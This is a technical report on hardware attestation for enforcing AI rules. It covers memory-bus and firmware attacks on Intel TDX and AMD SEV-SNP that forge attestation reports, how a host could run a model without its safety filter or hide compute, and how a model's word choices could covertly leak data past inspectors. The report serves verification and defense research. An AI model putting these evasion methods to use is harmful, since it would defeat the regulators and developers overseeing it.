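De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this works every time. In TDX's default mode, they used it to read the private memory of another customer's virtual machine. They also turned on the machine's debug mode by scrambling the encrypted setting, as Fabricked did on AMD's processors without extra hardware. The hypervisor could then copy the machine's memory in readable form and restore the original ciphertext, and the victim's attestation status didn't change.

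The attacker could read the victim's memory and turn on its debug mode only in the default mode, as The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) also reports. In the stricter mode, the processor rejects a block that one virtual machine writes into another's memory, because each machine has its own encryption key and the block's check value was made with the wrong one.

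The researchers also forged an attestation report in both modes. They launched their own virtual machine and used the false page tables to overwrite its launch measurement with that of a legitimate virtual machine. The stricter mode didn't prevent this because a virtual machine and its measurement share a key. When the virtual machine requested a report, the TDX module supplied the false measurement, and the report passed verification.

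The stricter mode is therefore much more useful to someone buying privacy than to someone checking a safety filter. It prevents the host from using DDRop to spy on another customer's virtual machine. But a host that wants to avoid the filter can launch its own virtual machine without one, give it the approved measurement, and receive the key to the model weights.

DDRop leaves Intel's signing keys secret, but the signed measurements can be false. It is more limited than TEE.fail in that every false report must come from a server with an interposer installed, but one false report is enough to obtain the key that decrypts the weights.

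DDRop also affects AMD's SEV-SNP, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes the effect there as more limited. The researchers claim forged reports only for TDX.

### BadRAM, WireTap and Battering RAM

BadRAM, from 2024, is one of three earlier attacks that used the same gaps in memory protection. It needs no interposer. Each memory module has a small chip that tells the processor how large the module is. According to ITPro's *Researchers claim an AMD security flaw could let hackers access encrypted data*, the researchers rewrote this chip so that the module appeared larger than it was. The extra addresses pointed to existing memory cells, so some cells had two addresses. The processor protects one of them, but the host can use the other. The researchers used this to fake SEV-SNP attestation reports and put backdoors into protected virtual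 machines.

Firmware can check for duplicate addresses when the server starts, and Intel and AMD both released software fixes, according to KU Leuven's announcement of the follow-up attack, Battering RAM. That attack uses an interposer that behaves normally during startup and begins redirecting addresses when the attacker flips a switch (researchers quoted in The Hacker News, 2025). The checks have finished by then, according to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment. The attacker can read and change the memory of SGX enclaves and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

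WireTap, published at about the same time, was the forerunner of TEE.fail and targeted DDR4, the previous generation of memory. It builds a dictionary of ciphertexts and recovers the key that SGX's Quoting Enclave uses to sign reports. An attacker with this key "can masquerade as genuine SGX hardware," according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

| Attack | Memory | Cost | Reads or alters memory | Premise broken |
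|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Modules with a rewritable size chip | Under $10 | Alters | Honest measurement and run-time isolation on SEV-SNP |
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | About $1,000 | Reads | Key secrecy on SGX |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Under $50 | Both | Run-time isolation on SGX, honest measurement on SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Reads | Key secrecy on SGX and TDX, run-time isolation on SEV-SNP |
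| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Under $200 | Alters | Honest measurement on TDX, and run-time isolation in its default mode |

The costs cover equipment only, and all of these attacks took skilled researchers a long time to develop. Later attackers have less to do because DDRop published its circuit-board designs and firmware, and Battering RAM released what people need to build its interposer. The newer DDR5 memory sends commands in a different format, which prevents the address trick in Battering RAM, but within a year DDRop found another way to alter memory.

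### What Intel and AMD say they promised

Both companies treat these attacks as outside their responsibility. In response to TEE.fail, AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says AMD plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) gives the same answer to the Battering RAM researchers.

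Intel declined to list WireTap and Battering RAM as vulnerabilities, noting that its 2021 paper had already described the limits of the encryption. After Chuang and colleagues extended the method to DDR5, Intel said its position had not changed. SC Media reports that both companies also placed DDRop outside their threat models, which list the attacks a product is meant to resist.

This is a fair account of what the technical documents promise. It is also a reasonable position for much of the cloud business, where the customer trusts the cloud company as a whole but worries about remote attacks by hackers or a dishonest administrator. Guards and locked server rooms can stop attackers who would need to bring circuit boards to the servers.

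The boundary is less firm in practice than the companies' statements suggest. AMD fixed the physical attack that ran researchers' code on its security processor, and called the fix defense in depth. That attack differs from TEE.fail largely in that new firmware could stop it. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that microcode can't change the memory encryption in existing processors, and SecurityWeek reports that no software or firmware update can fix Battering RAM.

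Critics reply that many people use TEEs because they don't trust whoever has the machine. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) writes in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE is meant to separate control of the data from control of the computer. Chuang and colleagues point to blockchain networks that anyone can join from anywhere by presenting a valid attestation report. BuilderNet, which assembles blocks of transactions for Ethereum, relies on TDX to stop its operators from cheating. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and profit by trading ahead of users without being caught.

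Some of the companies' descriptions encourage this kind of use. *SEV-SNP Overview*, a presentation by AMD's Brijesh Singh, recommends the product for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted." AMD wrote in an earlier white paper that encrypting all of a server's memory gives strong protection against snooping on the memory connection. Nagaraju Kodalapura of Intel lists protection against simple physical attacks, including memory probing, among the objectives of TDX. Singh's slides add that SEV-SNP protects a virtual machine only "in specific ways," and an attack using a custom interposer may not count as simple. But a buyer who read these descriptions could easily expect more protection than the threat models cover.

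The critics have the better argument when attestation is used to enforce an AI rule, because the host is the suspect and controls who enters the server room. Even if the developer accepts everything Intel and AMD say about their products, it has no reason to believe a report from the host's server. The companies' position means that a verifier needs separate evidence that nobody has tampered with the hardware.

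Intel advises people who rely on attestation to understand how well the platform is physically protected, and suggests that owners identify the machines they control by their certificates. Like the *TEE Anchor* proposal, this doesn't help when the owner is the suspect. Some blockchain projects have begun to require proof of a machine's location or to require that its chip be on an approved list.

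Future processors could restore some of the protection that the server versions gave up. *SecScale* (2024), which proposes a more secure server TEE, also identifies freshness as the guarantee that Intel gave up for speed and scale. *Secure Scattered Memory* describes a design that protects against replayed data but runs about 10% slower than AES-XTS. *SecDDR* (2022) would add a little security logic to the memory modules to encrypt the check values as they travel to and from the processor, with a negligible effect on speed.

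These overheads look low enough for AI servers, where hosts already accept some slowdown for confidential computing. But both are research designs, and *SecDDR* needs changes from both memory and processor makers. Protecting the check values would make it much harder to pass off old data as new, as DDRop does. It would not by itself stop TEE.fail, which never alters memory. Stopping that attack also requires encryption that produces a different ciphertext each time the processor writes the same value, as the original SGX did.

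## What a report is worth after a flaw is found

An attestation report that justified releasing the key to the model weights in January can be weak evidence by April if someone has since published a way for a dishonest host to obtain the same report. The report, though unchanged, then does little to distinguish honest hosts from dishonest ones.

Suppose an honest host always gets a valid report and a dishonest one gets it with probability f. If p is the verifier's confidence in the host beforehand, then:

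P(honest, given a valid report) = p / (p + (1 − p) f)

Suppose a verifier is 50% confident that a host is honest before seeing its report. If a dishonest host has a 1% chance of getting a valid report, seeing one raises the verifier's confidence to 99%. If that chance is 10%, confidence rises to 91%, and if any host can get a valid report, it stays at 50%. These numbers are invented for illustration. When chip makers recover from a flaw, they are trying to bring a dishonest host's chance of getting a valid report back down.

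### Security versions and the keys made from them

Intel and AMD give each part of their firmware a security version number, which they can raise when an update fixes a security flaw. AMD also derives its attestation keys from these numbers, so recovery goes as follows:

1. AMD releases corrected firmware with a higher number.
2. The host installs it, and the chip derives a new attestation key that the old firmware can't calculate.
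3. AMD issues a certificate for the new key, listing the versions it belongs to.
4. The verifier raises its minimum version and rejects reports signed with older keys.

The fourth step is easy to forget. According to notes on the IETF's wiki, AMD's certificate service supplies a certificate for whichever versions the request names, so a valid signature doesn't show that the machine has the fix. A presentation by AMD distinguishes the version a chip is running, the version it reports, and the oldest version it will go back to. The signing key comes from the reported version, as Edgeless Systems' *AMD SEV-SNP attestation* explains, so a verifier should compare that version with its minimum.

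Version numbers also don't always change after a fix. When AMD repaired the flaw that let researchers run code on its security processor, the Zen 3 update left the bootloader's version unchanged, so verifiers have to check a separate bit in the report.

The process works well for a flaw in replaceable firmware. Google reported EntrySign, the microcode signature flaw, in September 2024. AMD fixed it that December, and it became public in February 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD patches a critical microcode vulnerability affecting Zen 1 to Zen 4* (2025). Verifiers can now require the fix.

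### Intel's labels and the year-long delay

Intel does more of the comparison for the verifier. It signs and publishes a list that the security company Fortanix describes as a summary of which updates exist and which versions are insecure. Checking software compares the report with this list and returns a label.

| Label | Meaning | What the verifier still has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The machine has the latest fixes on the list | Whether the list is recent enough |
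| SWHardeningNeeded | The firmware is current, but software in the TEE must defend itself against a known flaw | Whether the measured code does so, because Intel's service can't tell |
| ConfigurationNeeded | The firmware is current, but a hardware setting may leave the machine exposed | Whether that setting matters for this use |
| OutOfDate | The machine lacks a fix | Whether to allow time for an update |
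| Revoked | Intel no longer accepts the machine's keys | Nothing, since the verifier should reject it |

A server labeled "UpToDate" may lack a recent fix. Intel prepares a new list when it discloses a flaw, but a verifier gets that list right away only if it requests the "early" version. The default version, called "standard," follows 12 months later. For the TDX migration flaw that let a host switch on debug mode, Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives February 10, 2026 as the date of the early list and February 10, 2027 as the date of the default. In December 2026, a verifier using the default can therefore still see "UpToDate" on a server that lacks a fix released ten months earlier.

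Intel allows extra time because an immediate change of status could cut off a large share of users whose machines hadn't been updated. That makes sense when everyone wants the update and some people are slow to install it, but a host that wants to avoid a safety filter would welcome the extra year. Scott_R_Intel's *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* describes how the verifier can ask for the early list instead, or for a particular round of updates between the early and late lists.

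After a processor's servicing period ends, Intel stops assessing it for flaws and no longer gives it a positive result in later lists.

### When a higher version can't help

No update can fix the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited, so the verifier has no safer version to require, and the machine keeps its "UpToDate" label.

Intel can revoke a stolen certification key only if it knows which key was stolen. Researchers announce when they have extracted a key, but a dishonest host would keep quiet, and its forged reports would look like those of any other machine. The key may also have been stolen before the host bought the processor. In *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*, a post on Intel's forum, Elod asked whether physically auditing a server and then locking it away would be enough to restore trust, since somebody could have extracted the key from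 a secondhand chip months or years earlier and saved it for later.

AMD's version-derived keys were supposed to limit this sort of damage, but Shen and Qin got around them on the Zen 3 generation using only software. They first installed old firmware with a flaw that AMD had fixed in 2021, and used it to run their own code on the security processor. The old firmware still couldn't read the root seed in the chip's fuses. It could write to them, though, and a fuse can change from 0 to 1 but never back. That was enough to find the seed:

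1. Note the chip's current attestation key.
2. Set one bit of the seed to 1 and restart the machine.
3. If the key has changed, the bit was 0. If it hasn't, the bit was already 1.
4. Repeat for all 256 bits.

By the end of the attack, the chip's seed is all ones, but the attacker knows the original and can use it to calculate the signing key for every firmware version, including versions AMD hasn't released yet. Shen and Qin also describe a second method, in which the attacker burns their own public key into the chip and signs firmware that has the highest possible version number, 255. The chip then gives that firmware a value equivalent to the root seed.

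AMD replied in April 2026 that it saw no need for action because the attack begins with a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that first stage as a legacy attack that modern firmware prevents. This is a fair answer to an owner who keeps the firmware current, but a dishonest host can reinstall the 2021 firmware, extract the seed, and sign reports that claim the newest version. Shen and Qin tested only one processor model, but a verifier who suspects the host has good reason to refuse the whole processor generation.

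### Fabricked, from August 2025 to April 2026

The other difficulty is the delay before the public learns of a flaw. Schlüter and colleagues told AMD about Fabricked, an attack that lets a host falsify measurements on AMD servers, about eight months before it became public. AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) gives the dates of the fixes.

| Date | What happened | What a verifier could have known |
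|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | The researchers told AMD privately | Nothing |
| November 26, 2025 | AMD released the fix for Zen 5 servers | That newer firmware existed, but not that it fixed this flaw |
| December 2 and 15, 2025 | AMD released the fixes for Zen 3 and then Zen 4 servers | The same |
| April 14, 2026 | AMD published the flaw and the minimum safe versions | Which earlier reports could have been false |

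The minimum SEV-SNP firmware version is 5 on Zen 5, 28 on Zen 4 and 29 on Zen 3. Most hosts could install the fixes only after AMD's release dates, because server manufacturers have to pass them on.

Keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix protects customers from outside attackers, and publishing Fabricked in August would have left every affected server exposed. But secrecy works less well when the suspected attacker is the host. From late November, a skilled host could have compared the old firmware with the new, worked out which check AMD had added, and known about the flaw more than four months before the verifier did.

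Suppose the developer in the running example collected a report from a Zen 5 server in January 2026. It showed version 4 and passed every check at the time. In April the developer learned that a host could have obtained the same report while running a filter that approved everything. The January report became less valuable, but it kept some value because the host would have had to discover the attack itself. A version 4 report from May is worth much less, since the researchers had published their code by then.

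The April announcement did not reduce the value of a January report showing version 5. But that report lost value too when Mior appeared in November 2026, because Mior falsifies measurements even on servers with the Fabricked fix.

### Enforcement records as legal evidence

KNOX, which keeps signed records of an AI agent's actions for regulators, is an early example of using TEEs to produce evidence. These records may have to last for years, and the January report shows what can happen to them.

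Suppose a regulator accuses the host in mid-2026 of having run the model without its filter in January, and the host presents its reports from that month. The reports can't clear the host, because the flaw could have let a cheating host obtain identical ones, but the flaw doesn't prove that the host cheated. An honest host would have lost much of its best evidence through no fault of its own. A law should therefore not treat a valid report as conclusive proof of compliance, and a court should be able to give the report less weight as researchers find new flaws.

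To make that possible, somebody has to keep the entire report, its certificates and, for Intel, the status list in use that day. A log entry that reads only "passed" can't be used later to work out which machines had the flaw.

The record also needs a reliable date. An attestation report doesn't contain one, and its random number shows only the person who chose that number that the report is recent. A host with a spare server on old firmware could produce a false report in May that contains January's random number. The developer can prevent this by sending a hash of each report to an independent timestamping service as soon as the report arrives. A timestamp doesn't help if the host was already cheating in January.

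### How strict a verifier can afford to be

Google's review of TDX notes that customers can have someone else verify reports but must decide for themselves whether to trust the machine. In the running example, the developer makes that decision each time it releases the key to the weights, and a strict policy can take the service offline.

The strictest option is to accept only patched machines from the day a flaw becomes public. Restarts are probably the smaller part of the burden. If a service has 1,000 servers, can spare 50 at a time, and needs two hours to update each group and reload the model, it finishes in 40 hours and never drops below 95% of capacity. Hosts can replace Intel's TDX module while virtual machines are running if the hypervisor supports it, but fixes to the boot firmware need a restart.

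Waiting for a fix could be far more disruptive. The full firmware package for Mior, for example, wasn't due until the month after the flaw became public. A developer who refused every affected machine until then could have shut down a service that ran entirely on AMD servers. Keeping some Intel capacity in reserve would reduce that risk, but the developer would have to support two platforms.

A grace period avoids the outage but gives a dishonest host time to use a published attack. The developer can reduce this problem by starting the period when the fix is released instead of when the flaw is announced. With a 90-day limit, the deadline for the Fabricked fix would have been February 24, 2026 on Zen 5 and March 15 on Zen 4, both before AMD published anything about the flaw. The developer wouldn't have needed to know what the new firmware fixed, but it would have had to watch for new versions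 and turn away honest hosts whose server manufacturers were slow to ship them.

The developer can also require simultaneous multithreading, which Intel calls hyperthreading, to be off. This blocks StackWarp and prevents leaks between two programs sharing a core. For several flaws, Intel returns "ConfigurationNeeded" when multithreading is on. Turning it off does nothing against Fabricked or Mior. Each core then runs one thread instead of two, which slows work on the main processor. An AI service should slow down less than most because the model runs on GPUs, and the slowdown is at least steady, with no sudden loss of servers when somebody publishes a flaw.

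In the running example, a sensible compromise is to be strict about starting new machines and more patient with those already running. Every new release of the key to the weights risks a leak that nobody can undo. A virtual machine that already has the key keeps running after the developer changes the policy, unless the measured software requires it to get permission again.

### Defenses that don't depend on a patch

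Because patches can't stop physical attacks, verifiers have started to look for other evidence about the machine, most of which comes from parties they must also trust.

| Defense | Premise it supports | New party to trust |
|---|---|---|
| List of approved chips | Key secrecy | Whoever checked the chips and maintains the list |
| Proof of location | Key secrecy, honest measurement and run-time isolation, against physical attacks | The data center's operator |
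| Stricter memory-integrity mode | Run-time isolation, in part | Nobody new |
| Check for altered memory at startup | Honest measurement and run-time isolation, in part | Nobody new, if the chip maker's signed firmware does the checking |
| Reports from two vendors' hardware | Key secrecy and honest measurement | The second vendor, and whoever compares the results |

A list of approved chips, like the one Apple keeps of its Google servers, makes keys stolen from any other chip useless. But if the host's own processors are on the list, the host can attack one of those, so the list's value depends on how well an independent party monitors them. That party also needs to account for each chip's history before installation.

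Proof of location, often called Proof of Cloud, is meant to show that a machine belongs to a known data center, which an ordinary report can't do. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* points out that anyone could run Google's published boot firmware on a server in a basement and get a TDX report that looked like one from Google's cloud. Google has since opened a public registry of its machines, where a verifier can look up the chip identifier from the Intel certificate. Flashbots, a company that builds blockchain software, has added this check to its verification library.

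Intel has a more general scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, that lets any data center operator sign a statement that a machine is in its inventory. Resetting the machine gives it a new identifier and voids the old statement, which offers a way to recover from a suspected theft. The same engineer found that the tools for it hadn't shipped and that AMD had announced no equivalent.

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes linking the virtual machine to the TPM in the server underneath it. The two record some of the same measurements, so a host can't easily combine evidence from different machines, and time limits on replies help expose a relay. This design therefore also supports binding, but it is harder to deploy. A separate blockchain alliance sends people to check the hardware one processor at a time, which would be slow for a large fleet.

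All of these methods show where a machine was when somebody last checked. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) favors such proofs but acknowledges that a dishonest operator could take an endorsed machine out of the building, and the machine would keep passing checks until the endorsement expired or somebody updated the inventory. The operator might not need to move it, since installing a DDRop interposer takes minutes. Proof of location is most useful when the host rents space from an independent company that keeps the host's staff away from the hardware, because a host with its own data center would be vouching for itself.

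The technical defenses require less trust but also protect less. TDX's stricter memory mode doesn't stop DDRop from falsifying measurements, and Battering RAM evades startup checks by activating only after they finish. Checking for duplicate addresses also can't detect an interposer that only observes memory traffic, such as TEE.fail's.

Requiring hardware from two vendors is more promising for protecting the filter than for protecting the weights. Suppose an Intel server and an AMD server both run the filter on each request, the developer compares their verdicts, and a dishonest host has a 10% chance of breaking each server. If the two chances are independent, the host has only a 1% chance of being able to falsify both verdicts. But if both servers also hold the weights, the host can steal a copy by breaking just one, and its chance of doing so rises from 10% to 19%. The developer could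 keep the weights on one server and run only the filter on the other, but a host that broke into the first could still run the model unfiltered.

The two chances also aren't independent when the host can open the servers, because TEE.fail and DDRop each worked to some extent against both companies' processors.

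## Checking a whole data centre run by the party under inspection

The defenses covered so far protect servers the verifier already knows about. A regulator who wants an AI company to filter every request also has to account for the company's other servers, including any it hasn't mentioned. Attestation does little to show that all of them have been counted. Under an international treaty, the verifier may also have to doubt the chip makers, whose certificates every earlier check relied on.

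### Who holds the machine and what they gain by cheating

| Setting | Who holds the machine | What the suspect gains by cheating | Attacks to plan for |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company rents a confidential virtual machine | A large cloud provider | Little, and discovery would cost it customers | Side channels and firmware flaws, used by dishonest staff or other customers |
| A person uses a small developer's AI agent | Usually a cloud provider that the user trusts | The developer saves the cost of the filter and can mislead users | Gaps in the measurement, wordings that evade the filter, and signed answers reused for other questions |
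| A regulator checks an AI company | The AI company | Revenue from requests that the filter would block | All of the above, plus physical attacks on memory and undeclared servers |
| States check each other under a treaty | The inspected state, or companies under its control | A military or economic lead | All of the above, plus backdoors added at the factory and help from a chip maker |

The physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models matter least to a cloud customer, because the provider would risk its business by reading one customer's data. The user of a small developer's agent is in a similar position if the agent runs in a large company's cloud. The developer under suspicion has no physical access to the server, so most of the risk is in the software.

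A regulator checking an AI company has a harder task, because the company owns the data centre. The regulator also can't use the strongest defense in the running example, withholding the key to the weights, because a company that trained the model already has the weights and can run them on any machine it likes. Some AI companies, including Google, design their own AI chips, so the company under inspection may also be the manufacturer that vouches for the hardware. But a regulator can fine the company, demand its records and question its employees.

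States checking each other may have no court to appeal to. Gloria Z adds that a state may have had access to the machines before inspections began, may influence chip makers, and can use its intelligence services to cheat.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts attackers by their resources. Companies would mostly attack firmware and software, well-funded groups would add some physical attacks, and states could use laboratories that edit the circuits inside a chip. Even a state couldn't do this to thousands of chips one at a time, so Ansari argues that the hardware can be breakable as long as it makes cheating more expensive than compliance for companies and leaves evidence that inspectors can find when a state cheats.

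This standard is too optimistic for attestation, though it is sensible for a device such as an off-switch, which an attacker has to defeat separately on every chip. The parts for DDRop cost less than $200, so an ordinary company could carry out physical attacks, and one stolen attestation key is enough to sign reports for any number of machines that don't exist.

### A second virtual machine beside the first

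Even if a server runs the approved virtual machine with its filter and the verifier has a valid report from it, the hypervisor can start another virtual machine on the same server with a different model and no filter. The measurement covers only what the host loaded into the first machine, and the isolation that protects that machine also prevents it from detecting the second. If every approved virtual machine in the building passed attestation, the reports still wouldn't reveal any unapproved ones.

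A verifier could require every GPU in the building to attest, but it would need a complete list of the GPUs. Each report would also show only what software controlled the GPU when the report was generated, and the host could use that GPU for something else an hour later.

How much a small gap matters depends on the rule. If a host skips the filter on 1% of requests, it breaks the rule 1% of the time. A limit on training is different, because a small amount of hidden computing adds up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, has proposed a treaty whose strict threshold is 10²⁴ operations. Gloria Z, who wrote on TEEs during a fellowship there, considers a data center with 10,000 GPUs, each performing 10¹⁵ operations per second. If the host secretly uses 1% of this capacity:

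hidden rate = 0.01 × 10,000 × 10¹⁵ = 10¹⁷ operations per second

time needed = 10²⁴ / 10¹⁷ = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days

Gloria Z rounds this to about 100 days and calls it a rough estimate. The estimate assumes that the hidden GPUs run continuously at full speed. If they averaged 40% of full speed, the host would still need only about 289 days. To make the host wait five years at full speed, inspectors would have to account for all but about six of the 10,000 GPUs.

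The hidden GPUs could also be spread across several buildings. Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, using ordinary internet connections. A state with ten such data centers might hide 1% of the GPUs in each and combine them.

A rule about training also lacks the safeguard of withholding the key to a model's weights. A host must obtain a secret model before it can run it unfiltered, but anyone with enough GPUs can write and start a training program.

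### Chip makers can certify a chip that doesn't exist

A verifier accepts an attestation report because certificates link the signing key to Intel, AMD or NVIDIA. The manufacturer could generate a key on an ordinary computer, certify it as belonging to a genuine processor, and use it to sign a report containing the approved measurement. The report would pass all five of the developer's checks even though no genuine processor was involved. Gloria Z points out that anyone who holds a real chip's key could also forge reports, and Intel keeps a copy of each processor's root provisioning key.

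Unlike the attacks described earlier, forgery by the manufacturer doesn't depend on a flaw that somebody could find and fix. The manufacturer also publishes the list of keys that verifiers should reject, so it could leave out the keys used in its own forgeries.

Gloria Z gives no example of a chip maker forging a certificate. A manufacturer has little reason to cheat an ordinary cloud customer, and exposure would ruin its confidential computing business. It might have more reason to help an AI company deceive a regulator, since AI companies are among its largest customers, but the forged certificate would be lasting evidence of fraud. The danger is greatest under a treaty, because a government could order a manufacturer to cooperate and keep quiet about it. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, and Gloria Z thinks relying only on manufacturers from one country is probably unacceptable.

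Governments already try to influence what goes into chips. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that in 2026 a US House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking in exported advanced chips. This gives foreign buyers a reason for suspicion, although a public law on tracking chips is far from a secret order to forge attestation reports. According to Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026), China is skeptical of Western verification technology and points to a 2025 dispute over Nvidia, which followed suggestions by US lawmakers that AI chips could be tracked and remotely disabled.

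A list of approved chips would exclude any fake chips invented later, provided both sides watched inspectors record each chip's public key. The list wouldn't help if the manufacturer had kept copies of the private keys in real chips. Gloria Z also suggests spreading trust across several parties by requiring a key from each, so that a forger would need all of them to cooperate.

### Open designs, chip fingerprints and sealed enclosures

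One way to rely less on manufacturers is to publish the design of the root of trust, the component that measures software and signs reports. The OpenTitan and Caliptra projects do this. Gloria Z noted that commercial products, including Chromebooks, already contain such open designs, and was more optimistic about them after seeing companies support them.

Publishing a design lets outsiders look for mistakes, as AMD's published firmware did, but it doesn't prove that the factory built that design. Ilhan and colleagues concluded in a survey that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture gives enough assurance against a highly capable attacker (cited in Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). An attacker could hide a flaw in a component bought from another company, change the chemical treatment of a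 few transistors, or swap the piece of silicon during packaging. Nobody can patch such a change once the chip is in use.

The root of trust is also a small part of the system. Even an open one would sign a false conclusion if the memory encryption elsewhere in the server let an attacker replay old data. Someone would also still have to certify its keys.

Physically unclonable functions address the problem of copied keys. Tiny random differences in manufacturing make each chip unique, even among chips of the same design. A physically unclonable function measures some of these differences and turns them into a secret that the manufacturer didn't choose and doesn't have to store. In principle, the manufacturer therefore has no list of secrets to leak or hand to a government.

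This still requires some trust. When a chip first produces its public key, somebody has to record that the key belongs to a real chip. A dishonest recorder could add keys that belong to no chip, so both sides would have to watch this step. According to Ansari, the technique also needs more research on its security and feasibility before anyone can use it to identify AI chips.

A sealed enclosure would help most against the physical attacks on memory. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "guarantee processor" attached to an AI chip, which could prove to outsiders what the chip has done and restrict what it does next. In the version that Ansari describes, this processor sits inside a sealed enclosure and monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. If someone breaks in, the enclosure erases its keys and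 can permanently disable the chip by blowing fuses. If the enclosure contained both a processor and its memory, an attacker would have to open it to put an interposer between them.

Nobody has built one of these devices and tested it against physical attacks. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years before enough chips contain them. The designers expect early versions to compromise on security. No published work has measured how much the device would slow the chip.

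Seals also hinder repairs. Meta reported 419 interruptions over 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, which Cankaya and colleagues convert to one failure per 50,000 GPU-hours. At that rate, a data center with 10,000 GPUs would have about five failures a day. A restart would fix some of them, but inspectors would have to attend each repair that broke a seal, or accept the host's word for what happened.

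### Recomputing a sample of the work

Attestation can't show what else a data centre is doing, so researchers have looked for checks that don't depend on the TEE. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes "compute accounting," in which the host keeps a register of what every chip did. Inspectors check that the register is correct and that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden training run.

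They can test the register by choosing entries at random and running the work again. If a fraction p of the entries are false and inspectors check k of them:

P(at least one false entry found) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of catching a host that falsifies 0.1% of its entries, and that about 300 checks give a 95% chance if it falsifies 1%. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre, so sampling remains practical for very large ones.

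The calculation assumes that inspectors recognize a false entry when they rerun it. But AI models can give slightly different answers to the same input because the order of calculations affects rounding. Cankaya and colleagues cite evidence that many systems give identical results if the hardware, software and grouping of requests are the same. They also cite evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek has published software that makes a large commercial model's results repeatable. The host would have to record the hardware, software and grouping of requests for every job.

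Inspectors also need somewhere to do the work. The host won't want to send its models and its users' conversations to a rival's computers, so both sides would have to trust the same data centre, which *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls "a tall order." Gloria Z suggests using confidential virtual machines, which would bring back the weaknesses of TEEs, but the party under inspection wouldn't have to control the servers. Free Times reports that Amodo Design, a company, is developing recomputation as a commercial method.

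Sampling can catch a host that describes its work falsely, but not one that leaves a job out of the register, because inspectors have no entry to choose. To find omitted jobs, they need evidence that doesn't come from the host's own records.

### Watching the cables and the power supply

Cankaya and colleagues propose getting this evidence from the cables that connect a data center to the outside world:

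1. All traffic passes through a gateway. The gateway overwrites the parts of each message's header that could carry hidden information, and releases messages on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries very little.
2. Where the gateway needs random values, both sides supply numbers. Each commits to its number before seeing the other's, so neither controls the result.
3. A processor that the inspectors trust hashes the contents and sends them only the hashes.
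4. An optical splitter, a passive part that copies the light in a cable, lets the host confirm that nothing else goes to the inspectors.
5. The inspectors later pick some hashes, and the host has to produce the matching data for recomputation.

This design avoids the problem of vendor keys because the two sides don't have to trust the same processor. The gateway makes it difficult to get the results of hidden work out of the building, but it doesn't detect the work itself.

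The main remaining leak is in the model's answers. A language model often has several acceptable next words, and a host could choose among them to spell out a secret message. Recomputation limits this to about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that 200,000 GPUs, each generating 2,000 tokens per second, could still leak 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a terabyte in under three days. The same calculation for 10,000 GPUs gives about 46 days. This is the worst case, in which every GPU is answering users at full speed and the host controls every answer. More repeatable software could reduce the leak further.

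So far the gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation, which handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical data centre link carries 100 gigabits per second, but other researchers have built header-cleaning devices that run at that speed. Inspectors would also have to make sure that the building had no other way to send data out, such as a radio or a hard drive carried by hand.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes tapping the connections inside the data centre as well, using devices that both sides have examined and that record a random sample of the traffic. A separate layer of analog sensors would serve as a backup. Internal taps should be better at finding hidden training, because GPUs that train a model together exchange a lot of data, but they would also reveal more of the host's secrets to inspectors.

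Power meters are much easier to install, and data centres already have them. Ansari reports that large training runs draw high power steadily for long periods. Ansari also reports that programs combining power readings with data on network and processor use have recognized training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, though in settings where nobody was trying to disguise their work. Ansari found no published false-alarm rate for detecting training by power use alone. Meters are probably better at revealing an undeclared data centre than at revealing 100 misused GPUs among 10,000, because those GPUs might draw about as much power for a secret job as for their declared one.

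### Timing how quickly a GPU answers

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to check whether a GPU's memory holds what the host claims. An inspector fills most of the memory with random data and, at an unpredictable moment, sends the GPU a fresh number. The GPU has to combine the number with data from many unpredictable places in its memory and send back a hash. If the host has moved the random data elsewhere to make room for another job, the GPU has to fetch that data over a slower connection, and the answer arrives late.

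On an NVIDIA H100 with 60 gigabytes of random data, the delay was more than 350 milliseconds, which is easy to detect over a network. When the researchers ran a large language model on the same GPU, it pushed some of the random data out of memory, which slowed the answers. Smaller models fit beside the data and caused less delay.

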